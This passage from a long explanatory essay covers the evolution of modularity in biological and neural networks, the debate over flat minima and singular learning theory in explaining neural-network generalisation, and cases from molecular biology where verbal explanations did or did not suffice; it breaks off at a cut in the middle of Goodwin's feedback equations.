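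With small steps, the assumption about slopes is the same rule as gradient descent, so the theorem also covers a trained neural network with a single linear layer and a penalty on the squares of its weights. The proof doesn't extend to practical networks, which are nonlinear.

### Whether nature changes in this way

The linear model implies that organisms in a constant environment should lose their modules. Kashtan and colleagues cite some support for this. Bacteria that live as parasites inside cells seem to have less modular metabolic networks than soil bacteria, and ribosomal proteins, whose function has hardly changed during evolution, are typically less modular than proteins that keep taking on new specialised roles. But these correlations may have other causes. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*,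 cite work suggesting that modularity in metabolic networks could arise simply from the way the networks grow.

Clune and colleagues doubt that enough environments change in a modular way, or change fast enough, for this to explain much of the modularity in nature. Variation from place to place is common, but it may not be enough to produce modularity. In the simulations in *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009), each place had its own goal, built from the same subgoals as the others. Networks adapted well to their own places, but they became modular only when local populations occasionally died out and migrants recolonised the empty places.

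A reader on the Alignment Forum raised a different difficulty. A soil microbe that lives for a week may be born in winter or in summer. Its genome doesn't have to evolve back and forth with the seasons if it encodes a sensor that switches on the appropriate behaviour. A researcher replied that other work covers this case by requiring a single gene network to produce different activity patterns from different starting conditions.

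Results on gene networks suggest that this distinction matters. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, selecting for a second activity pattern as well as the first raised the average modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46, and the increase was greater in sparser networks. In the simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, targets alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings, even when only half the genes took part in the contest. This model also represented genes and disturbances differently from earlier ones, so the alternation may not explain the result. Still, keeping part of a target fixed while the rest changes is not always enough to increase modularity.

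### Connections that cost something

The main alternative explanation is that connections take resources, so selection for less wiring might produce modules as a side effect. The neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal suggested this in the nineteenth century, but nobody had tested it in an evolutionary setting before Clune and colleagues did.

The experiment used small evolved networks connected to an artificial retina of eight pixels. A network had to report whether there was an object, defined as one of a list of patterns, on both the left and the right. In one treatment, selection depended only on performance. In the other, it also favoured a lower sum of the squared lengths of the connections. Selection took this sum into account only 25% of the time, so that performance mattered more. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, and the task never changed.

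| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Median Q of the best networks** | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| **Median share of correct answers** | 98% | 100% |
| **Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules** | 0% | 56% |
| **Median generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side"** | 65 | 3 |

A higher modularity score (Q) alone would have been weak evidence, because a penalty on connections makes networks sparser, and Clune and colleagues found that networks that incur little of this penalty tend to be more modular even when they are random and useless. The separation of left from right inputs is better evidence, because it shows that many of the modules matched parts of the task.

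They also tested other explanations for the result. Replacing the penalty on connection length with a random second objective didn't have the same effect, so having two objectives was not the cause. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length worked about as well. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one did not produce modules, or even sparser networks. Combining the penalty with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

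Clune and colleagues also used a task that can't be divided into left and right, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Networks with a connection cost were still more modular than those without, though less so than on the divisible task. So some modularity can evolve without matching any modules in the environment, which doesn't fit the lesson of *Evolution of Modularity*.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that a connection cost also leads to hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules. Without the cost, networks didn't become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

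Wentworth thinks connection costs are plausibly a major cause of modularity in the brain, where wiring takes up space and energy, but doubts that they are the main cause throughout biology. Clune and colleagues suggest possible costs in other systems. For example, a gene has limited room nearby for the proteins that regulate it, and a protein has limited surface for binding to others. They acknowledge that these costs still need investigating.

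The linear model also had a cost for connections, but there it favoured the tangle. The reason is that "connections are costly" can mean several things, which give different results for the two matrices in the earlier example:

| Cost | Modular: rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Tangled: every entry ½ |
|---|---|---|
| **Sum of squared strengths** | 2 | 1 |
| **Sum of strengths** | 2 | 2 |
| **Number of connections** | 2 | 4 |

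A penalty on the sum of squared weights is larger for one strong connection than for two weak ones, while a penalty on the number of connections is smaller. Someone who reasons only that penalized connections should be rare will assume the second kind of penalty without noticing. Engineers who train neural networks commonly use weight decay, which is the first kind, so they can't assume that it will produce modules just because Clune's penalty did.

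### How mutations change a connection

Friedlander and colleagues found a third way for modularity to evolve, which requires neither changing goals nor a penalty on connections. Most simulations mutate a connection by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplying the strength by a random number is more realistic, because mutations change the energy of a chemical bond roughly additively, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy.

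Friedlander and colleagues' simplest example has two numbers, x and y, that must add up to 1. With additive mutations, a population spreads out along the line of solutions. With multiplicative mutations, it collects near (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose y has fallen to 0.01. An additive mutation of 0.1 raises it to 0.11, but multiplying it by 1.1 only raises it to 0.011. Numbers near zero therefore tend to stay there when mutations are multiplicative. Friedlander and colleagues solved this case analytically, and the solution matched their simulations.

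They then simulated a system with two layers, represented by matrices A and B whose product had to equal a goal matrix G. If G is the identity matrix, which passes every input to its own output, any invertible matrix A will work as long as B is its inverse. Almost all of these pairs are non-modular, and the simulations with additive mutations produced non-modular pairs, while those with multiplicative mutations produced pairs in which both matrices were modular.

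This result depends on several conditions. If the goal isn't modular, multiplicative mutations still remove as many connections as possible, but the remaining ones don't form modules. If selection is too strict, populations get stuck in tangled solutions. If connection strengths can't be negative, additive mutations can also produce sparse networks. For the identity matrix, this happens because when a matrix and its inverse both have no negative entries, each has exactly one non-zero entry in every row and column.

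This result can be reconciled with Clune's finding that a bias towards removing connections didn't help, because the bias matters less than how slowly small connection strengths change. Friedlander and colleagues got similar results with a symmetric rule that was equally likely to strengthen or weaken a connection, because small strengths still changed slowly. In Clune's networks, a removed connection could return at full strength in a single mutation. The verbal description "mutations tend to weaken connections" fits both experiments, so it would predict the same result for each.

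The mechanism doesn't carry over automatically to neural networks, because gradient descent subtracts a step from each weight, and the rule doesn't shrink that step when the weight is small. In some networks the slope of the loss shrinks with the weights, which could have a similar effect, but an engineer would have to check whether it does.

### The search for a selection theorem

In 2022 Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and a colleague called Avery, mentored by Wentworth, set out to find the general result he had asked for. They began the work at AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, and published it as *Selection Theorems: Modularity*. They first tried to build a more gears-level model of how changing goals cause modularity, then widened the project to other causes. They hoped eventually to prove one or more selection theorems specifying exactly when modularity arises in any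 kind of system.

The team's first difficulty was measuring modularity. Q is defined on graphs, so applying it to a neural network requires choosing how to turn the network's weights or activity into edges. Researchers have done this in several ways, and the team saw no deep reason to prefer any of them. Two strong connections may also cancel each other out, in which case Q counts a link where no information passes. The team suspected that the right measure would be based on information rather than connections, and wrote a post about the problem.

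Defining a modular change of goal was also difficult. The team proposed that a change from one loss to another is modular if there are two networks, one that does well on each loss, whose parameters differ in only one submodule. A reader pointed out that a network often needs only about 10% of its parameters to do its job. Any two losses would then count as modularly related, because one could change only the working 10%. One of the researchers agreed that this was a very good point. The reader could show the flaw in two sentences because the definition was precise.

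Another reader suggested that if a task divides into parts, it should be easier to train a separate module for each part than to train the whole network at once. Bushnaq's team objected that an optimiser uses only the overall loss. If one module is working perfectly and another is failing, the loss is high, and the optimiser may damage the working module while reducing it. But the team thought a different version of the idea might work. As networks grow, there may be so many interactions between parameters that the only practical way to improve is to set many of them to zero. That would explain why small networks from the 2000s were tangled while organisms and large modern networks have modules. A simple test would be to train networks of different sizes and see whether modularity increases with the number of parameters.

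### How the explanations compare

Wentworth's two criteria were precision about when an argument applies and enough structure to adapt it.

| Explanation | Precision | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing goals, in words** | Low: leaves open which goals share parts and how fast they must change | Some: suggests that constant surroundings lead to tangles |
| **Changing goals, simulated** | High for the circuits tested, unknown for others | Low: each new case needs another run |
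| **Changing goals, linear model** | High: known failures for several conditions | High for linear systems |
| **Connection costs, in words** | Low: leaves open how cost depends on strength | Some: suggests where to look for costs |
| **Connection costs, simulated** | Good: controls rule out several rival causes | Low |
| **Mutation rules** | High for two variables, moderate for matrices | Good: the reason small numbers stay small applies to other systems |

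The verbal accounts were imprecise in ways that mattered in practice, because "costly connections" and "mutations that weaken connections" each covered cases with opposite results. This supports Wentworth's view that explanations sensible people would accept can be inadequate for learning systems.

The linear model's central idea, however, can be explained in words with little loss. Each goal allows many solutions, switching between goals quickly rules out all but the ones that suit every goal, and those are modular only if the goals divide in the same way. Someone who understands this can work out what will happen with a constant goal or with goals that share a tangled solution. Because the mathematics made this explanation easier to find but is mostly not needed to understand it, modularity supports the shape claim and the usefulness claim more than the claim that understanding requires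 a formal proof.

None of this work provides the general explanation Wentworth wanted. Clune's networks became modular with a constant goal, and Friedlander's did so with a constant goal and no penalty on connections, so neither a changing goal nor such a penalty is necessary for modularity. The proofs cover linear systems, and the nonlinear results come from simulations of small networks. Looking back on *Evolution of Modularity*, Wentworth wrote that his view still needed a more formal and general model.

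In all three routes, many designs perform equally well or nearly so, and another goal, a penalty or the way mutations work decides between them. A general theorem might use this shared feature. Friedlander and colleagues describe their mechanism in these terms, as a drift among genotypes that all produce the best available result. Wentworth's preference for broad optima would be another way of choosing between such designs, and McDougall and Bushnaq's team had some theories under which modular solutions tend to be broader.

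Informal accounts have nevertheless produced some good predictions. Ramón y Cajal's idea about wiring held up in simulation more than a century later. The idea that organisms match their surroundings led researchers to look for less modular metabolism in parasites, and they found it. Wentworth also expected trained neural networks to contain modules people could recognise, and cites findings that many do. That last prediction doesn't follow from changing goals alone, because engineers usually train a network on one fixed loss. The training data may be varied enough to act like changing goals, but the verbal account doesn't specify how much variety that would take.

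## Why flat minima were thought to generalise, and what formal work changed

Wentworth expected broad optima, his term for flat minima, to explain good generalisation as well as modularity. Researchers had already argued in the 1990s that networks at flat minima will do well on new examples. Twenty years later, others found a simple counterexample to the usual versions of this argument, and a branch of statistics now offers a way to fix it.

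### The argument from precision

If the loss is drawn as a curve, a flat minimum is the bottom of a wide valley and a sharp minimum is the bottom of a narrow one. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings where the error stays roughly constant, and presented an algorithm to search for one.

Researchers expected flat minima to generalise because a network in a flat region has a short description. Suppose a weight between 0 and 1 can lie anywhere in an interval 0.1 wide without much effect on the loss. Recording it then means distinguishing only ten possibilities, which takes about 3.3 bits. If the interval is 0.001 wide, recording the weight takes about 10 bits. A network with a short description can memorise less of its training data, which is also the idea behind the compression bound discussed earlier.

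Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, used this argument to explain a practical problem. Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a sample of examples, called a batch. Larger batches let engineers divide the work among more processors, but the resulting networks often do worse on new examples. Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with batches of 256 examples, and again with batches containing a tenth of the training data. They then searched a tiny box around each solution for the highest loss, and used the size of the rise as a measure of sharpness. Three of the networks gave these averages over five runs:

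| Network and task | Accuracy on new examples: small batch | Accuracy: large batch | Sharpness: small batch | Sharpness: large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully connected, handwritten digits** | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| **Deep convolutional, ten kinds of picture** | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| **Deep convolutional, 100 kinds of picture** | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

These networks reached almost perfect accuracy on the training examples with both batch sizes. Keskar and colleagues concluded that the noise in small batches knocks a network out of narrow valleys until it reaches one too wide for the noise to dislodge it. Large batches estimate the slope more accurately, so a network that enters a narrow valley stays there.

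Some of their results fit this picture less well. Around the sharp solutions, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions and was fairly flat in the rest, so the image of a narrow valley is misleading. Several changes meant to improve large-batch training, such as adding altered copies of the training examples, reduced the gap in accuracy, but the solutions were still relatively sharp.

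*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) aimed to close the gap while keeping large batches. A network trained with large batches gets fewer updates from each pass through the data. According to a 2021 survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations*, researchers found that having fewer updates was the real cause of the gap, and that adjusting the number of updates removed it completely. Engineers have also trained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 pictures and no loss of accuracy. They increased the step size in proportion to the batch size and started with smaller steps.

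### Two settings, one function

The counterexample comes from Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. It works for networks made of rectified units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. The smallest such network has one weight leading into a unit and one leading out. If the first weight w₁ and the input x are both positive, the output is w₁w₂x. Suppose the input 1 should produce the output 1. A common choice of loss is then

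L = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have a loss of zero and compute the same function, so they make the same prediction for every new example.

Researchers usually measure sharpness with the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how quickly the slope changes in each direction. Its trace is the sum of the curvatures along the axes. At any minimum of this loss, the trace is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the loss to 0.005 at the first setting and to 0.5 at the second.

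Multiplying all the weights in one layer by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by it has the same effect in larger networks. Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make the largest curvature at almost any minimum arbitrarily large. So every flat minimum that generalises well has a very sharp counterpart that generalises equally well, which means curvature alone can't explain generalisation.

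Measuring the volume of the flat region, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition suggests, doesn't solve the problem. In the example, the loss stays below 0.005 as long as w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1, so for a given w₁, the allowed values of w₂ cover an interval 0.2/w₁ wide. The region between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = 10 has an area of about 0.46, as does the region for every tenfold step after that, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues proved that the flat region around every minimum of such a network has infinite volume unless a whole layer of weights is zero, so by this measure all of these minima are equally flat.

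Keskar and colleagues had also measured sharpness in 100 randomly chosen dimensions, and Dinh and colleagues couldn't make this measure fail by rescaling the weights. But they showed that engineers can make a given minimum flatter or sharper than the others by choosing different parameters to describe the same functions.

The two-weight example is less of a problem for the description-length argument than for the curvature measure. Going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) stretches a small patch of settings tenfold in one direction and shrinks it tenfold in the other, so its area stays the same. The weight w₂ now needs more bits and w₁ needs fewer, but the total doesn't change. The trace rises because it adds the curvatures, and one increases by much more than the other decreases. The mistake was to treat curvature as a measure of the total number of bits the weights need.

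The example also helps with the disagreement between Wentworth and the reader who doubted that broad and robust optima were different things, suggesting that moving the parameters a little to the left is much like moving the environment a little to the right. That is true if the loss depends only on the distance between a parameter and a target, as in (w − e)², where e stands for the environment. But (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, so any change in the inputs or the desired outputs affects them equally. They are therefore equally robust to changes in the environment, although (10, 0.1) is about 50 times sharper. This shows that breadth, at least when measured by curvature, is different from robustness.

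The correlation between flatness and generalisation can fail even for solutions that training finds, and not only for lopsided settings like (10, 0.1), which training may never produce. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. But *Flatness is a False Friend* (2020) reports that some training methods produce solutions that generalise better even though they are 30 times sharper by measures based on the Hessian.

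### How fast the volume shrinks

Singular learning theory replaces the size of the low-loss region with the rate at which it shrinks. The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, and AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), an interview with a mathematician who applies it to neural networks, introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to include them. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε gets smaller,

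V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

apart from factors that depend on the logarithm of ε. The constant c depends on the units, and the exponent λ is the learning coefficient. A small λ means that the region shrinks slowly as the limit on the loss gets stricter.

The losses w² and w⁴ each have a single parameter and a minimum at w = 0. For ε = 0.0001, w² stays below ε when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, an interval 0.02 wide. The interval for w⁴ is 0.2 wide, which is ten times as wide. At ε = 0.00000001, it is 100 times as wide. In general, the widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4), so λ is ½ for w² and ¼ for w⁴. The curvature of w⁴ is zero at the minimum, so its Hessian there is the same as that of a completely flat loss.

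Rescaling the weights doesn't affect λ. In Dinh's example, the allowed interval for w₂ is ten times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). But dividing ε by 100 makes the interval ten times narrower at both settings, so λ is ½ at each. More generally, a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive numbers. This can change c but not the exponent λ.

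The inverse has to be smooth as well. If w = u³, the loss w² becomes u⁶, and the interval for u is 2ε^(1/6) wide. The exponent has changed from ½ to 1/6 because the inverse, a cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. Bayesian statistics avoids this problem because it measures volume with a prior, a probability distribution over the settings before any data arrive. Converting the prior to the new coordinates keeps each region's probability the same, so λ is still ½. A prior also prevents infinite volumes, since its total probability is 1.

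### From volume to learning

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one set of parameters. It keeps a probability for every setting and updates all of them as data arrive. After n examples, a setting with an average loss of L has its prior probability multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(−nL). Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the local minimum therefore count for very little. The volume of the remaining settings in a region is about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total weight is roughly e^(−nL) n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this weight is the free energy:

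F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner gives more weight to regions with lower free energy. If two regions had the same minimum loss, with loss w² in the first and w⁴ in the second, 10,000 examples would give the second region ten times the weight of the first. The second region is also ten times as wide as the first at ε = 0.0001.

Suppose region A has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, while region B has a loss of 0.110 and a λ of 20. With 1,000 examples, the free energy is about 445 for A and 248 for B, so the learner favours B. With 100,000 examples, the figures are about 10,576 and 11,230, so it favours A. The switch happens at about 31,000 examples. Theorists call it a phase transition, and the picture of wide and narrow valleys gives no way to predict when it should happen.

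In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters, none of them redundant, λ is d/2. Statisticians have long used (d/2) log n as a penalty for complexity, where n is the number of examples. Redundant parameters can make λ much smaller, so a large network can behave like a model with far fewer parameters. Under Watanabe's conditions, a Bayesian learner whose model includes the true distribution has an expected prediction error of about λ/n when n is large. With 50,000 examples, an ordinary model with 1,000 parameters would have an expected error of about 0.01. If redundancy reduced λ to 50, the expected error would be about 0.001.

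### Whether a low λ means a simple function

These results suggest an explanation of why neural networks generalise. Learning favours regions with low λ, low λ means few effective parameters, and functions with few effective parameters are simple. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, rejected the last step. How well a learner generalises depends on which functions it tends to learn. This depends on its prior and on its parameter-function map, the rule that turns each parameter setting into a function. Skalse argued that since the theorems apply to good and bad maps alike, they can't explain why neural networks do better than other learners.

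Skalse illustrated this with a polynomial that has 15 parameters:

f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

Given the single data point f(1) = 1, the constant function f(x) = 1 seems the simplest choice. Skalse claimed that f(x) = x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more of the other parameters can vary without changing the function, and that the learner will therefore prefer the most complicated solution.

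The calculation doesn't support this. With one data point, changing θ₁ can always correct the output, so λ is ½ at every solution. With enough data to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient adds ½ to λ, so λ is 5/2 for each of the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴.

The number of parameters in a product affects only the logarithmic factors. If a and b each lie between −1 and 1, then a is within 0.01 of zero in 1% of cases and ab is within 0.01 of zero in about 5.6%. The ratio between the two grows slowly as the limit shrinks, reaching about 10 at 0.0001. These logarithmic factors, rather than λ, bias the learner towards x⁴, the direction Skalse expected.

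A simpler model supports Skalse's general point. In f(x) = a³ + bx⁴, the constant function 1 is given by a = 1 and b = 0. Each parameter contributes ½ to λ, so λ is 1. The function x⁴ is given by a = 0 and b = 1. Near a = 0 the loss grows only as a⁶, so a contributes 1/6 instead of ½, and λ is 2/3. By this measure x⁴ is simpler than a constant, but only because the constant term is written as a cube.

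Murfet accepted that such models exist. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, he explained that λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct setting within a given model, which differs from the complexity of the function itself. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it needs can generalise at all, but agreed that it did not yet explain why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Skalse replied that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also said he had met people who believed the theory had already explained why neural networks generalise on such data, and that some introductory posts could give that impression.

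Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, objected to another part of the criticism. Skalse had written that the theory ignores the prior and the parameter-function map, but λ is calculated from both, together with the data distribution. An unusual map, such as the cube, gives an unusual λ. Foré's point is compatible with Skalse's main conclusion, since someone still has to work out what λ is for real networks and why it should be low.

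One contributor to the discussion sketched why data that a smaller network could have produced should give a lower λ. Suppose three hidden units are enough to produce the data, and an engineer trains a network with four. The spare unit can copy another unit's inputs and gradually take over its output without changing the function. If the spare unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both zero, either set can vary freely as long as the other stays at zero. If the data require all four units, the network has none of this freedom. Skalse thought this amounted to assuming that the inductive biases of neural networks match the world. The contributor answered that the argument assumed only that small networks describe the world well.

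Skalse's preferred explanation is that simple functions take up exponentially more of a neural network's parameter space than complicated ones. Another contributor pointed out that the standard argument for this also has a gap. It proves that complicated functions can't take up much space under any simple map, including the map for polynomials, but it doesn't prove that simple functions take up a lot. Some simple maps leave many simple functions with very little space, and those models generalise poorly. Neither account explained why neural networks generalise better.

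### What gradient descent adds to the problem

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learners with unlimited independent examples, and they require the loss to be analytic (roughly, extremely smooth). Skalse gave an example of what can happen without smoothness. The loss min(|x|, |y|) is zero along both axes. If x and y lie between −1 and 1, the tenth of each axis nearest the origin contains about a tenth of the region with loss below ε, however small ε becomes. The origin, where the axes cross, therefore never comes to dominate that region, whereas the most singular points can dominate when the loss is smooth. Rectified units also have corners, but Skalse didn't think this was necessarily a serious problem, since smooth functions can approximate them closely. He thought it might become one when combined with the assumption of unlimited data.

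That assumption can cause problems even when the loss is smooth. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* warns that the theory's approximation could be very inaccurate for large networks with limited data, and that its exact form requires an exact singularity. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has a λ of ½, because the w² term dominates when w is very small. But at ε = 0.0001 the low-loss interval is 0.195 wide, almost the same as for w⁴ alone, so a learner with 10,000 examples would behave as if λ were about ¼. Murfet treats the formula's accuracy as an empirical question, and said he had been pleasantly surprised by how well it worked with fairly small amounts of data.

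The largest gap is between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Gradient descent only searches locally, and no theorem in the exchange shows that it ends up in each region as often as the free energy predicts.

Skalse considered the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian sampling unimportant because experiments show that the two are quite similar. Some evidence supports this. Theorists proved one bound on generalisation only for exact Bayesian sampling, yet it gave fairly tight predictions for networks that ordinary optimisers had trained on three sets of small images. The bound also rose with the actual error when researchers randomised more of the labels. Murfet thought the difference was probably larger than Skalse did. Another researcher called it much more important than many people realise, and gave the example of small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic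 of a clock face), some of which memorise the answers even though a general solution is available. Skalse replied that Bayesian sampling would also produce memorising networks some of the time, and asked whether training produced them more often than the theory predicts.

The answer still matters for practical purposes. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most methods of aligning AI systems work by changing the training data, which indirectly changes the network's internal structure and how it generalises. It draws on the theory of how Bayesian learners choose between regions to link data to structure. Engineers could use that theory to design training data only to the extent that gradient descent selects regions in a similar way.

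### What the mathematics added

Between 1997 and 2017, researchers used "flat" for the volume of a region, for the curvature at its lowest point and for the highest loss nearby. On a drawing of a single valley, all three seem to describe the same thing. Once Dinh and colleagues wrote them down as separate definitions, an example with two weights was enough to show that they are not equivalent. In the counterexample, multiplying one weight by ten and dividing the next by ten leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. This is easy to put into words, and someone could have noticed it without any theorems, so the case supports the usefulness claim more clearly than the shape claim.

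The informal argument was right that volume matters and that a solution that tolerates imprecise weights has a short description. Singular learning theory kept both ideas and replaced the faulty measurement. It also does better on the four questions for proof-shaped arguments. It defines its terms and states its conditions, and both a condition and the result are known to fail for min(|x|, |y|). Its weakness is adaptation, because nobody in these exchanges could replace the Bayesian learner with gradient descent and keep the rest of the proof.

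Wentworth's claim that real searches find broad optima is missing the same step. The theory defines "broad" in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, but his claim is about gradient descent and evolution, and the theorems cover neither.

Engineers fixed the poor generalisation of large-batch training without waiting for the formal work. They found by experiment that they could do it by changing the number and size of the updates. Someone who trusted the explanation that large batches lead to sharp minima would have kept the batches small, and the measures of sharpness seemed to support that decision.

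## When words and diagrams were enough in biology, and when they were not

Biologists have explained things in words and drawings for much longer than engineers have trained neural networks, and later experiments and calculations show how well many of those explanations worked. The objector to Wentworth's claim wrote that people in many fields reach gears-level understanding without formalisation. The objector named none of these fields, but molecular biology is a good candidate.

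### How cells copy DNA

In 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick proposed that DNA consists of two strands wound round each other, each a string of four chemical units called bases. Adenine pairs only with thymine, and guanine only with cytosine, so the order of bases on one strand determines the order on the other. Watson and Crick noted that this pairing suggested how cells copy genes. The strands separate, and each acts as a template for a new partner.

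Biologists could imagine other schemes: the original double helix might stay whole while the cell built a completely new one, or the strands might break so that every later strand was a patchwork of old and new pieces. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl published a test in 1958. They grew the bacterium *E. coli* on heavy nitrogen until its DNA was denser than usual, then switched it to ordinary nitrogen. They spun the DNA in a salt solution to see how much of it had each density.

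| | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| **Each strand is a template** | All hybrid | Half hybrid, half light |
| **The old helix stays whole** | Half heavy, half light | A quarter heavy, three quarters light |
| **The strands become patchworks** | All hybrid | All between hybrid and light |
| **Result** | All hybrid | Half hybrid, half light |

Anyone can work out these predictions by drawing the strands and counting. The template account also passes the tests for gears. Someone who forgets one strand can reconstruct it from the other, and a different result would have shown which part of the account was wrong. The account predicts that hybrid DNA contains one heavy strand and one light one. Meselson and Stahl heated hybrid DNA to separate its halves and found that they differed in density.

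Mathematics helped Watson and Crick find the structure of DNA. In 1952 Crick and two colleagues published a theory of how helices scatter X-rays, and he and Watson used measured distances between atoms to build their model. But nobody needed equations to understand the copying mechanism.

The verbal account left one quantitative problem. In 1954 Max Delbrück argued that two intertwined strands would be very hard to separate. By modern figures, *E. coli* has to undo about 440,000 turns in roughly 40 minutes, or 11,000 a minute. Watson and Crick's account included no mechanism for this. Biochemists later found enzymes that cut strands, let them untwist and rejoin them.

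### How a bacterium switches genes on

*E. coli* makes large amounts of the enzymes that digest lactose only when lactose is present. François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained this in 1961 with the lac operon model. A repressor molecule binds to a short stretch of DNA, the operator, and blocks the genes beside it. When lactose enters the cell, a substance made from it binds to the repressor, which then detaches from the DNA.

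A cell with a broken repressor gene or a damaged operator makes the enzymes all the time. The mechanism predicts that adding a second, intact copy of the whole region will distinguish the two defects. The added copy's repressor can drift through the cell and control both copies, but its operator can control only the genes beside it, so genes next to a damaged operator stay on. Experiments confirmed this difference. A student who forgot which part was a stretch of DNA and which was a free molecule could work it out from these results.

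Jacob and Monod thought the repressor was probably RNA. In 1966 Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated it and found that it was a protein. Their explanation survived because it relied on what the repressor does, not what it is made of.

Another part of the system is harder to handle in words. One of the genes makes a pump that brings lactose into the cell, so a cell that has already switched on takes in more lactose and tends to stay on. In 1957 Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner found that, at some concentrations of a lactose-like chemical, each cell makes the enzyme either at full rate or hardly at all. Words are enough to explain why this loop can have two stable states. Predicting which concentrations allow both requires knowing how fast the pump works and how sharply the genes respond.

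### Blending inheritance

Charles Darwin and most of his contemporaries thought offspring blend their parents' characteristics. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending was a serious problem for natural selection. An animal with a useful new trait would have to mate with ordinary animals, so its offspring would have half the advantage and their offspring a quarter. A defender of Darwin could reply that new variation keeps appearing. Both arguments sound reasonable, but we can't tell from them whether variation appears faster than blending removes it.

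Ronald Fisher made the comparison precise in 1930. Suppose a trait has variance V, the average squared distance from the population's mean. If parents pair at random and each child is exactly halfway between them, the variance among the children is

(V + V) / 4 = V / 2

Half the variance disappears in each generation, and after ten generations less than 0.1% is left. To keep the variance constant, half of it would have to be new in every generation. If mates resemble each other, with a correlation of r, the children's variance is (1 + r)/2 times the parents' variance. Even with a correlation of 0.5, only about 6% of the original variance would remain after ten generations.

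Gunawardena (2014) writes in *Beware the tail that wags the dog* that Jenkin's objection undermined many of Darwin's informal arguments but wasn't fatal. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton developed formal arguments for how a population could keep its variation despite blending inheritance. The better answer came from Gregor Mendel's genetics, in which parents pass on genes intact.

Even after biologists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, verbal reasoning could mislead them about populations. The statistician Udny Yule reportedly expected a dominant gene for short fingers to spread until three people in four had them. In 1908 the mathematician G. H. Hardy replied with a few lines of algebra. Suppose a gene has two versions with frequencies p and q, where p + q = 1. Random mating gives the three possible pairs in proportions p², 2pq and q². The frequency of the first version is then p² + pq,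 which is p again. Random mating therefore doesn't remove variation, and a gene doesn't spread merely because it is dominant.

Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright then worked out how selection, mutation and chance change such frequencies. They showed that even a slightly useful gene can take over a large population, while chance matters more in a small one. Gunawardena thinks they could only have done this with mathematics.

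### Feedback that cycles or settles

Many organisms keep a rhythm of about 24 hours even without light or other cues to the time. In *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen trace how biologists explained this rhythm in fruit flies. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer reported mutant flies with a short cycle, a long cycle or no cycle, and located all three mutations in a single gene, *period*. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash found that the gene's RNA rises and falls every day, and that its protein follows about eight hours later. They proposed that the protein blocks its own gene.

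This loop is easy to follow in words. The gene makes protein, the protein blocks the gene, the remaining protein decays, and the gene starts again. But the same words also describe a system that settles at a level where production balances decay.

Brian Goodwin had already written equations for this kind of loop in 1965, starting from the lac operon. If all three molecules decay at the same rate k, the equations are

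dx/dt = a Kⁿ / (Kⁿ + zⁿ) − kx

dy/dt = bx − ky

dz/dt = cy − kz

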